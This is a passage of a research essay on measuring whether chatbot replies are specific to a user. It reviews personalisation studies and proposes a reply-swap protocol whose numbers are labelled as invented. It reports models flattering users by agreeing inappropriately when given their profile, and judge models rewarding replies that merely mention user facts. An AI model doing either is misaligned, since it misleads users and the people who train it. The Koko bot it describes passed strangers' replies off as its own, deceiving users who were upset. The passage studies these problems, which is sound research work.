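A team at Meta included a condition missing from DeepMind's trial of relationship advice, in which the model saw a stranger's profile. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages that invited agreement with something the model should have questioned, each tailored to a particular fictional user. Putting that user's profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. Another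 user's profile made little difference, and a long, unrelated conversation about science, maths and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points.

Here the effect clearly depended on whose profile the model read, but it made the replies worse. The rise varied widely by model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The same problem could affect the invented scores. If the chatbot uses details about the woman to tell her what she wants to hear, judges who read her true situation may find the reply more fitting, and part of the 0.6 would reflect agreement rather than insight.

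### What people thought of personalised replies

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked whether people who know something about a user prefer a personalised reply to a generic one. They started with the conversations of about 50 users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A model listed lasting facts about each user, and human annotators checked them.

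The annotators doubted or rejected many of the facts, more often than they did facts from invented conversations, which researchers commonly use for such tests. Over half of the doubtful facts were lasting traits inferred from thin evidence, such as a claim that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. Others came from mistaking the content of a task for information about the user, such as a claim of five years' marketing experience taken from a fictional cover letter.

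Three annotators and five models chose which facts should influence the reply to a new request. Each annotator marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. An untrained small model even marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the models only the facts that most annotators considered relevant. Each of the five models wrote one reply using those facts and one generic reply. The same three annotators saw the two replies in random order and rated their preference from 1 (strongly for the generic reply) to 5 (strongly for the personalised one). In 54.6% of cases, the personalised reply scored 3 or less, meaning it tied with or lost to the generic one. Even the best two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged only slightly above 3, and two others did worse with personal facts than without them.

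The five models also acted as judges, and all of them rated the personalised replies higher than the annotators did. One reason was that several open-weight models (models that anyone can download) gave higher ratings to replies that merely mentioned a user's attribute, such as one that begins "Given your interest in machine learning" and then gives the usual advice. The annotators' ratings differed by only 0.03 points between replies that mentioned an attribute and those that did not. The difference was nearly as small for GPT-5.4, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated replies that mentioned an attribute 0.39 points lower.

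The models that mentioned user attributes most often in their own replies also rewarded such mentions most as judges, though this pattern is tentative because there were only five models. A company that used such a judge to improve its chatbot could end up with one that recites facts about its users and gets higher scores for doing so.

The human ratings were not very consistent either. The annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.325, and the best judge models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at about 0.37. Those models were therefore about as good as another annotator at telling which replies were better, but they exaggerated how much personalisation helped.

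A more serious limitation is that the annotators were not the users. The users hadn't asked the questions themselves. Zhang and colleagues took 41 requests from a separate collection and paired them with users whose facts might be relevant. The annotators had to imagine how a stranger would feel about a reply to a question the stranger had never asked. The real user might have liked a reference that the annotators thought pointless, or found it intrusive. Zhang and colleagues say that the user should ideally be the judge.

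The study also had no replies based on a different user's facts. Some personalised replies may have won because the prompt made the model's writing more concrete, not because the facts were right. We can't say how much the preference for those replies depended on the facts being about the right user.

### Measuring specificity without judges

Software can also compare a reply with the right and wrong contexts. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 comment on thousands of scientific papers and automatically matched its comments with human reviewers' comments. For papers in *Nature* journals, 30.85% of GPT-4's comments matched a given reviewer's, slightly more than the 28.58% overlap between two reviewers.

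To test whether the comments were generic, the researchers swapped GPT-4's comments between papers in the same journal and category. The overlap with human reviewers' comments fell to 0.43% for the journal papers, and from 39.23% to 3.91% for papers from a machine learning conference. Generic advice, such as testing a method on more datasets, would still have matched after the swap, so most of the matching comments must have been specific to their papers.

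This is stronger evidence than judges' ratings of the same comments would be, because GPT-4 had to raise points that a reviewer had raised independently and couldn't score well by repeating what a paper said. But the swap was less demanding than one between two unhappy employees, since papers in the same category can be about quite different things. There is also no independent review of a chatbot user's life to compare a reply with. The nearest equivalent would be to ask a friend or counsellor what they think is really troubling the user, then check whether the chatbot's reply agrees with them more than a reply to someone else does.

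Other studies give the wrong context to the model that writes the reply. *PRIME* (2025) describes a personalised model tested on 41 active users of an online forum. Its performance fell on all four measures when it received another user's history, even that of the most similar user. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replace records of a user's past behaviour one at a time with similar records from other people, to measure how much each record helps a model predict what the user wrote or chose.

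Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the user's own record improves the prediction by 0.30 and similar records from other users improve it by 0.22 on average. Most of the benefit then comes from having any relevant example, and only 0.08 is specific to the user. Liu and colleagues count a benefit as specific only if the user's records as a whole work better than no records. Otherwise, records that made the prediction worse could still count as personal because other users' records made it even worse. The method needs a known right answer, such as the score a user gave, so it can't be applied directly to advice about a miserable job.

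*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured both specificity and how personalised a voice assistant, ARC, seemed to its users. The analysis covered 473 conversations between ARC and 80 people aged 65 to 80. Over three days, the participants talked about their mood, memory, physical health and social life, and looked back on their past. ARC had a profile of each person's health and summaries of relevant earlier conversations.

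Viranda and colleagues used a program that converts texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They used it to compare ARC's replies with three kinds of context: the participant's own information on the conversation's topic, the participant's information on other topics, and other participants' information on the same topic.

The replies were 1.81 standard deviations closer to the participant's information on the session's topic than to their information on other topics. But they were only 0.08 standard deviations closer to the participant's own information than to other people's, and this difference was no larger than about 0.2 for any type of conversation. When the session was about exercise, ARC talked about exercise, but what it said was almost as close to other participants' profiles as to the participant's own.

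Participants nevertheless thought ARC tailored the conversations to them. On average, they rated the tailoring to their health 3.97 out of 5, to their abilities 3.91 and to their preferences 3.79. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, these ratings are 70 to 74, within the range people gave the stock personality descriptions.

This doesn't prove that the participants read themselves into generic replies. The comparison used only the profiles and summaries, so it would miss a reply that responded well to something a participant had just said. The profiles also came from the same questionnaires and may have been very similar, which would shrink the gap even if ARC used them well. A program that compares meanings also can't detect whether ARC slowed down for someone who was struggling. Still, the ratings show that people can find an assistant personalised even when it makes very little distinctive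 use of the information it stored about them.

### Echo, truth and novelty

A reply can do well in most of these tests by repeating what the user said. One sentence in the reply to the woman mentions her four years in the office and her manager's theft of the report. That sentence fits her situation perfectly but looks like a mistake when paired with another employee's, so the judge may realise that the pairing is false. A reply made up of this sentence and several Barnum statements could therefore have a gap much larger than 0.6 without containing any inferences.

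Researchers could measure this by adding replies that repeat the user's details but otherwise contain only generic statements. If these replies had a gap of 0.5 and the chatbot's had a gap of 0.6, inference would account for only 0.1. Researchers could also remove the repeated details from every reply before the judges see it.

To do that, they need a way to sort the claims in a reply, and *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) offers one. Twelve models received three facts about each of 150 fictional people, then did tasks such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's flat. A separate model sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four groups, and agreed with a human annotator on about 90% of a sample of 400.

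On average, 25.9% of a model's claims were echoes, meaning they repeated the facts it had received. About a third were reasonable inferences, one step of common sense beyond the facts. Another 10.5% relied on stereotypes about people of that kind, and 31.1% had no basis at all. The share of unsupported claims varied from 27% to 59% depending on the task. Some tasks, such as describing the flat of a software engineer who climbs and has a cat, are hard to do without inventing most of the details.

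Sun and colleagues labelled claims by whether the evidence supported them, so a claim counted as unsupported even when the person's full profile showed it to be correct. That is fair for a lucky guess, but it could also penalise a real insight that takes more than one step, like the character reader's conclusion about the widow's money and her plans to remarry. Researchers also should not leave the labelling to the model that wrote the reply. Across the 12 models, those that labelled the fewest of their own claims as unsupported tended to make the most unsupported claims, although the estimate is imprecise.

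Even with every echo gone, an outside judge has only the woman's message to go on. The judge can see that the remark about Priya goes beyond her message, and may find it plausible, but can't tell whether it is true or whether it was new to her. She may have told her sister the same thing weeks ago, or she may never have connected her dread of Mondays with wanting somebody's good opinion. A remark that seems obvious to a stranger could change how she sees the job, so the comparison also needs users to rate replies to their own messages and to other people's.

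## Swapping replies between users to measure how much is specific to each

Researchers can also show the woman in the accounts office a reply that the chatbot wrote for another unhappy employee. If she finds it just as perceptive as her own, her high rating of her own reply is poor evidence that the chatbot understood anything particular about her.

### What comes close to a swap

A peer-support service called Koko once showed thousands of people replies written for someone else, though not to test how specific the replies were. Koko's users post short accounts of their problems through messaging apps, and other users reply. *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (Morris, Kouddous and colleagues, 2018) describes a bot that answered some of the posts in 2016. It searched about 73,000 old posts for one about a similar problem, then passed on a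 user's reply to that post as if it were the bot's own.

Users rated 79% of 3,770 replies written for other people "ok" or "good". A 17-year-old who was afraid to go to the grocery store alone received a reply meant for someone who was scared to leave the house. Its writer said that they dealt with anxiety too and that things would get better, and the 17-year-old rated it good. Another user, who liked a girl but lacked confidence, got a reply saying that guys love "a girl who is herself" and rated it bad.

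In the live service, fresh replies from other users got significantly better ratings than old ones, but the fresh replies were also labelled as human and the old ones as the bot's, so the difference doesn't measure how much a reply loses when it goes to the wrong person. In a later experiment, Morris and colleagues gave everyone fresh human replies, and 60.6% of users rated them good when told that a person had written them, against 51.6% when told that the bot had. Judging by the paper's chi-square statistics, and allowing for group sizes, the ratings differed about three times as much in the live service as in this experiment. The label therefore probably explains only part of the larger gap, and the mismatch between reply and reader may explain some of the rest.

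An older experiment measured felt insight more directly. In *Are the Effects of Dream Interpretation on Session Quality, Insight, and Emotions*, Hill, Diemer and colleagues (1993) tested whether people benefit from dream interpretation only because they project their own concerns onto the dream. Sixty students each spent up to an hour with a therapist, interpreting their own dream, a stranger's dream as if it were theirs, or a troubling event from their own life. The stranger was the same sex as the student and about the same age.

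Students rated the depth of the session 6.16 out of seven with their own dream and 5.52 with a stranger's, which is about what clients give ordinary therapy sessions. Insight gained averaged 1.47 and 1.09 on a three-point scale. Only the difference in insight passed the strict significance threshold that Hill and colleagues had set. Students seem to have gained a good deal from a stranger's dream, but less than from their own. But they knew whose dream it was, so the label may account for some of the difference.

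Two experiments with language models used false information about the reader. In *AI and My Values* (2026), 20 people rated unlabelled answers that a model based on either their own values or the opposite values. Most found the opposite answers easy to spot, though one person rated both kinds highly on a question about good and evil. Opposites are easy to reject, as with the inverted personality profiles. Participants also commented often on style, and an answer can sound like someone while misrepresenting their values.

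In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, GPT-4 wrote political messages that were tailored to readers' true attributes, tailored to false ones, or not tailored at all. Accurate tailoring was no more persuasive than the best untailored message. Showing readers messages tailored to false attributes is close to swapping replies between users, but the experiment measured changes of opinion, not whether readers felt understood.

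No published experiment appears to have asked chatbot users to rate two unlabeled replies, one to their own message and one that the same chatbot wrote for someone else. Carlson and others did something similar with personality descriptions, and researchers can adapt their designs.

### A protocol for chatbot replies

The following protocol is a proposal, so all the ratings that go with it are invented.

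1. A few hundred users each describe a situation that is troubling them, and the same chatbot replies to each of them with the same settings.
2. The researchers choose two more replies for each user. The matched swap comes from a user of similar age and the same sex who raised the same topic, and the off-topic swap from a user who raised a different one. Every reply serves once as an own reply, once as a matched swap and once as an off-topic swap.
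3. Users reread their message, then see the three replies in random order and without labels. They rate each from 0 to 10 for how well it shows an understanding of their situation.
4. Users guess which reply answered their message, and then the researchers tell them.

Step 3 would benefit from a second question about how well the reply would also suit other people with the same problem, since people seldom make that distinction unless asked.

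When the woman reads the off-topic swap, a reply about a divorce, she will realise that some replies are not hers and may examine the next one more suspiciously. Random order spreads this suspicion evenly over users' own replies and the matched swaps but doesn't remove it. As a check, the researchers can compare only each user's first rating, which they gave before another reply could make them suspicious. This uses a third of the data, so the estimate will be much less precise.

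### The generic share depends on the floor

Suppose own replies average 7.8, matched swaps 6.6 and off-topic swaps 3.0. An off-topic reply shows what users give a polite, well-written text that has nothing to do with their problem. Own replies score 4.8 points more than that and matched swaps 3.6 points more. The generic share is the part of the rise that any reply on the topic would achieve:

(6.6 − 3.0) / (7.8 − 3.0) = 75%

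The generic share would be 6.6/7.8, or 85%, if it were measured from zero instead of from the off-topic swap. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so anyone who reports a generic share has to report the floor as well. They should also report the difference of 1.2 points, which doesn't depend on the floor.

The estimated generic share depends on the score that irrelevant advice would get. *Effect of Tailoring in an Internet-Based Intervention for Smoking Cessation* compared tailored with untailored advice on quitting. After a month, smokers with tailored advice scored 15.91 on a scale of perceived tailoring, and those with untailored advice scored 14.22. Measured from zero, the untailored advice got 89% of the tailored score. If irrelevant advice would have scored 10, the generic share would be only 71%. The trial had no irrelevant advice, so we can't say which is closer.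 Even a high generic share doesn't mean that the specific part is unimportant. Despite the small gap in perceived tailoring, 15.2% of the tailored group had given up smoking at one month, compared with 9% of the untailored group, although the difference had disappeared after a year.

The generic share also depends on how closely the researchers match the users whose replies they swap. The topic "unhappy at work" covers both the woman and a nurse on night shifts. If the researchers match her with another office worker whose boss takes credit for her reports, the swapped reply might score 7.2, and the generic share would rise to 88% without any change in the chatbot. A broad topic makes any reply look more personal, because a reply can seem specific just by mentioning an office. The researchers should say how they chose the matches, and could report the share for both a loose match and a close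 one.

The 75% could come from one warm opening sentence, so it isn't a share of the text either. It includes good general advice as well as Barnum statements.

### Generous users and popular replies

A user may rate a reply highly because she rates everything highly, or because everyone likes that reply. A simple model separates these from fit:

rating = mean + rater effect + reply effect + fit effect (own reply only) + error

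The rater effect is how generously a user rates replies compared with other users, and the reply effect is how highly users in general rate a reply. The fit effect is the average gain in rating when users rate the reply written for them. The table below gives invented ratings by three users with the same topic, each of whom rates all three of their replies. Each user's own reply is in bold.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
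|---|---|---|---|
| User A | **8** | 6 | 7 |
| User B | 7 | **8** | 6 |
| User C | 6 | 7 | **9** |

Users' ratings of their own replies, shown on the diagonal, average 8.33, and the other six ratings average 6.50, so the fit effect is 1.83. If user C were more generous and gave every reply an extra point, both averages would rise by a third of a point and the fit effect would stay the same. The same would happen if everyone gave reply C an extra point. Both averages rise equally because each user and each reply appears once on the diagonal and twice off it. The protocol has the same balance, although each user rates only one matched swap.

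We can also estimate the fit for a single user. User C gave her own reply a 9. She gave the other users' replies 6.5 on average, and they gave both her reply and each other's replies the same average. Neither her generosity nor her reply's popularity explains the extra 2.5 points, so her fit is 2.5. The same calculation gives 1.5 for each of the others, for an average of 1.83. An average fit of 1.2 might mean that nearly every user gained a little, or that the replies fit one user in five very well and the rest not at all. A single rating is too unreliable to tell these apart, so each user would have to describe several situations.

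We can test whether the 1.83 could be chance with the method O'Keeffe used with the mediums. There are six ways to give each of three users a different reply. The true pairing has a total of 25, and the other five have totals of 18 to 22. The true pairing would have the highest total by chance one time in six, so a result from three users is weak evidence however well the replies fit. With five users, this would happen by chance one time in 120.

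### Older research on judging people

Psychologists met the same problem when they tried to measure how well people understand each other. In a typical study, a judge guessed how someone had answered a questionnaire, and the researchers treated the accuracy of the guesses as a measure of empathy. Cronbach's 1954 technical report, *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, showed that such a score mixes several things. A judge can score well by using the same part of the rating scale as everyone else, or by knowing who tends to give high answers in general.

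The two components that matter most here are stereotype accuracy, which is knowing how people in general answer each question, and differential accuracy, which is knowing how particular people differ from that pattern. A judge can have high stereotype accuracy without being able to tell two people apart. The ratings of matched swaps depend largely on something like stereotype accuracy, and the fit effect on something like differential accuracy.

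Cronbach also worked out when a judge should try to tell people apart at all. If the judge's average guess is right, the mean squared error on a question is

s² + t² − 2rst

where *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of the judge's guesses, *t* is the true spread, and *r* is the correlation between guesses and truth. The error is smallest when *s* equals *r* times *t*.

Suppose a teacher estimates the IQs of a class with a true spread of 16 points, and the estimates correlate with the true scores at 0.40. The typical error is smallest, at 14.7 points, when the teacher's estimates have a spread of only 6.4 points. Giving every pupil the average produces an error of 16 points. Spreading the estimates by the full 16 points produces an error of 17.5, which is worse than giving everyone the average, even though the estimates contain real information about each pupil. Cronbach cites evidence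 from Gage that judges make better predictions about a stranger when they describe a typical member of the stranger's group than when they try to describe the individual.

A chatbot faces the same choice. If it knows little about Priya, a reply that would suit most unhappy employees may be more accurate than a bold guess about her. A small fit effect can therefore come from a chatbot that is sensibly cautious or from one whose guesses about individuals are too bold and often wrong, and reading the replies would show which.

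Later researchers use different names for much the same distinction. In Biesanz's social accuracy model, normative accuracy means seeing how someone resembles the average person, and distinctive accuracy means seeing how they differ from the average. *Who Did I Swipe On?*, which applies the model to online dating, isolates the distinctive part by subtracting the sample's average answer to each question from each person's answer.

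*Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* (Tissera, Lydon and Human, 2022) notes that when people judge each other, they generally show less distinctive accuracy (seeing how someone differs from the average person) than normative accuracy (seeing how someone resembles the average person). A large generic share would therefore not be unique to chatbots. As with outside judges, replies from users' friends would give a usable comparison for the chatbot's 75%.

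These studies compare a judge's impressions with what the person, and sometimes people close to them, said separately. A swap instead uses the user's reaction to the reply, so it measures how much better the reply seems to fit the user it was written for, which is not quite the same as its accuracy.

### Choosing instead of rating

Users can also read four replies on their topic and try to pick the one written for them, as in the earlier tests with personality descriptions. If 55% pick their own, where guessing would give 25%, the share who recognise it, corrected for guessing, is (55 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 40%. With 100 users, the true figure behind the 55% could easily be from 45% to 65%, which puts the corrected share between 27% and 53%.

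When a user chooses between the reply to her own message and replies to other people's, the result will depend on the question. If she is asked which reply answered her message, the details it repeats from that message will identify it. She may prefer a stranger's reply when asked which one shows the best understanding of her situation, and that would be a more interesting result. A habit of rating everything highly doesn't affect a choice between replies, but a reply's general appeal does, so every reply should appear equally often as the right answer and as a decoy.

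### Changing the text and the label separately

A user who reads an unlabelled reply may assume it was written for her, and we know that this belief raises ratings. The researchers can also measure this effect by telling users that a reply was written for them or for someone else, independently of who it was actually written for. Each user should see only one version, because she won't believe both that a reply was written for her and that it wasn't. The averages below are invented.

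| | Told it was theirs | Told it was someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| Own reply | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Matched swap | 6.6 | 5.0 |

Receiving their own reply instead of a stranger's raises users' ratings by 1.2 points when they think the reply is theirs and by 1.5 when they don't, for an average text effect of 1.35. Labeling a reply "yours" raises ratings by 1.3 points for users' own replies and by 1.6 for swapped ones, for an average label effect of 1.45. With these numbers, whether users believe a reply is personal would matter slightly more than whether it is. Users would rate a stranger's reply they believed was theirs (6.6) above their own reply they believed was a stranger's (6.5).

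The wording of the question matters again, because someone told that a reply was written for another person can reasonably say that it shows no understanding of her. That would inflate the label effect. It would be better to ask how well the reply fits her situation, which she can answer the same way whoever it was written for.

Users must also believe the label that says whom a reply was written for. A user who reads about her own four years in the accounts office, her manager and Priya will not believe that the reply was written for someone else, so this design works only if the researchers first remove such details.

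### Separating echo from inference

Details that the chatbot repeats from the user's messages distort the results of the basic protocol as well as the scores of outside judges. Part of the 1.2-point difference between own replies and matched swaps may reflect only this copying.

The simplest control is a reply that only restates the user's message. If the user rates it as highly as the full reply, the chatbot's inferences added nothing to the rating. A lower rating is harder to interpret, because the user may just miss the comfort and advice in the full reply.

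A better control replaces the other user's details in the matched swap with the woman's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such replies average 7.3, compared with 6.6 for swaps and 7.8 for own replies. Getting the details right then accounts for 0.7 of the 1.2-point difference. Inference could account for at most the remaining 0.5, and some of that may come from other things, such as a tone that suits her.

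Repeating what a user said may not always raise a reply's ratings, since it hardly affected annotators' ratings in the study by Zhang and colleagues. But a user may react differently from an annotator when the reply repeats a detail she has just confided.

Researchers could also swap only the inferences. They would keep the generic sentences and the woman's details in her reply, but replace the two sentences about Priya with an inference from another employee's reply, perhaps that she is less tired of the work than of pretending to like it. The rest of the text needs to stay the same because, according to Dickson and Kelly, two studies found that the tone of a whole personality sketch affects whether people accept its individual criticisms.

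Users could then mark each inference as true, false or uncertain, and say whether they had already thought of it. Suppose they accept 70% of the inferences written for them and 50% of those written for others. A user is then 1.4 times as likely to accept an inference if it was written for her. If an inference is equally likely to have been written for her or for someone else, her accepting it raises the probability that it was written for her from 50% to only about 58%. The second question would show how many of the inferences users accepted were new to them.

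Some users will recognise their own reply even after this editing. A user may guess right because the reply fits her so well, so excluding everyone who guessed right at the end could remove the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They can report the fit effect with and without these users, and treat the lower figure as a cautious estimate.

### Long conversations

Most chatbot users who feel understood have had a whole conversation, not just one reply. Researchers can't swap conversations turn by turn the way they swap single replies, because each message answers the one before it. If the chatbot suddenly asked a user about someone else's divorce, the user would probably ask what it was talking about, and the rest of the conversation would be about the mistake.

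In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) had pairs of students chat by text for 15 minutes about a cartoon of famous people. Four times during the chat, software secretly connected them for 30 seconds to students who were discussing a different cartoon. Afterwards, 13 of the 34 students in the analysis said that all the messages they received had come from their partner, although they stood to win $3 for a correct answer. When the researchers described such a mix-up to 20 other people, all of them thought it would be noticed.

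The true number who missed the mix-up may be higher, because people who expect a trick tend to see one. Among 20 students whose conversations were left alone, six said that someone had interfered. If the others guessed at the same rate, only about 45% of the 34 really noticed, though this is a rough estimate because the groups were so small. Readers who knew what to look for later identified 35 of the 40 crossed transcripts. So if a user doesn't object to a strange reply, that is weak evidence that it suited her. A swap experiment should give some users three different replies to their own message, to measure how often people suspect a swap when there is none.

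A practical alternative is for researchers to let each conversation finish, ask the chatbot for a short account of what is really troubling the user, and then swap these accounts between users as they would single replies. This tests the chatbot's interpretation of the whole conversation, but not the timing and tone of its earlier replies.

Researchers can also swap the history and keep the latest message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with fictional users in a study of sycophancy. Before each of 3,298 test messages, they could insert a conversation of about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) that matched the fictional user or one that matched somebody else, and they varied the user's profile separately. With real users, the chatbot could answer the woman's latest message after reading her own earlier conversations, another employee's or none, and she could rate the three answers. The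 message should be short, since a long one would contain most of the information the chatbot needed, whichever history it had read.

### Privacy and deception

Swapping replies shows one user's troubles to another. The reply to the woman mentions her job, her manager's conduct and a colleague's name, and the users most similar to her are the most likely to know someone involved. Zhang and colleagues warn that even public collections of chatbot conversations can contain sensitive information. Researchers should therefore collect new messages from people who have agreed that strangers may read the replies, and let them approve the edited replies before anyone else sees them. Swapping histories needs the same care, because the chatbot may mention something from the other person's history.

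Deception is harder to justify when people are upset. Koko did not tell its users that the bot's words came from other people. A user who confides in a chatbot and then learns that the comforting answer was meant for a stranger may feel foolish and be less willing to ask for help again. A swapped reply may also contain advice that could harm the person who receives it.

Researchers can avoid much of this by telling everyone at the start that some of the replies answer other people's messages, without saying which. This may lower all the ratings, but it should change the fit effect less, because that effect is a difference between ratings. Researchers can also ask users about a problem that is now over. Users are then less vulnerable, and knowing how things turned out helps them judge whether an inference was right. But people who are no longer in distress may read themselves into a reply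 less eagerly. In either case, researchers should check the swapped replies for dangerous advice and direct anyone at risk to proper help.

Researchers could vary how strongly users believe a reply was written for them, without lying, by stating odds. They would tell half of the users that there is an 80% chance the reply was written for them and the other half that there is a 20% chance, then choose the replies by those odds. With 500 users, about 50 would be told 80% but get a stranger's reply, and about 50 would be told 20% but get their own. Since nobody could be sure whose reply they were reading, what users are told would probably have a weaker effect than it would with a flat statement.

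After a swap, researchers should tell each user which reply was written for them before the user acts on any of the replies. In their relationship-advice trial, Akbulut and colleagues similarly sent a message to everyone who had finished at least one session, including those who dropped out, telling them which version of the chatbot they had talked to and that it had been designed for the experiment.

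### How many users

The number of users needed depends on how small a fit effect the researchers want to detect, and on how much the difference between own reply and matched swap varies from user to user. Suppose this difference has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.5 points at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

((1.96 + 0.84) × 2.5 / 0.5)² = 196 users

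The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting an effect of 1.2 points would need only about 34 users, and detecting one of 0.25 points would need 784. So 196 users should be enough for the basic protocol, and also enough to detect the 0.5 points left after the echo control if those differences vary by the same amount.

The generic share would still be fairly uncertain. With 196 users, a difference of 1.2 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.85 to 1.55. Even if we knew the 4.8-point rise above the floor exactly, the share could be from 68% to 82%.

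Varying the label takes more people, because each user sees only one version and differences in how generously people rate no longer cancel out. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the researchers need about 500 users in four equal groups to detect a text or label effect of half a point. They would need about 5,600 to test whether the right text matters more when users think the reply is someone else's, as in the invented table (1.5 points against 1.2).
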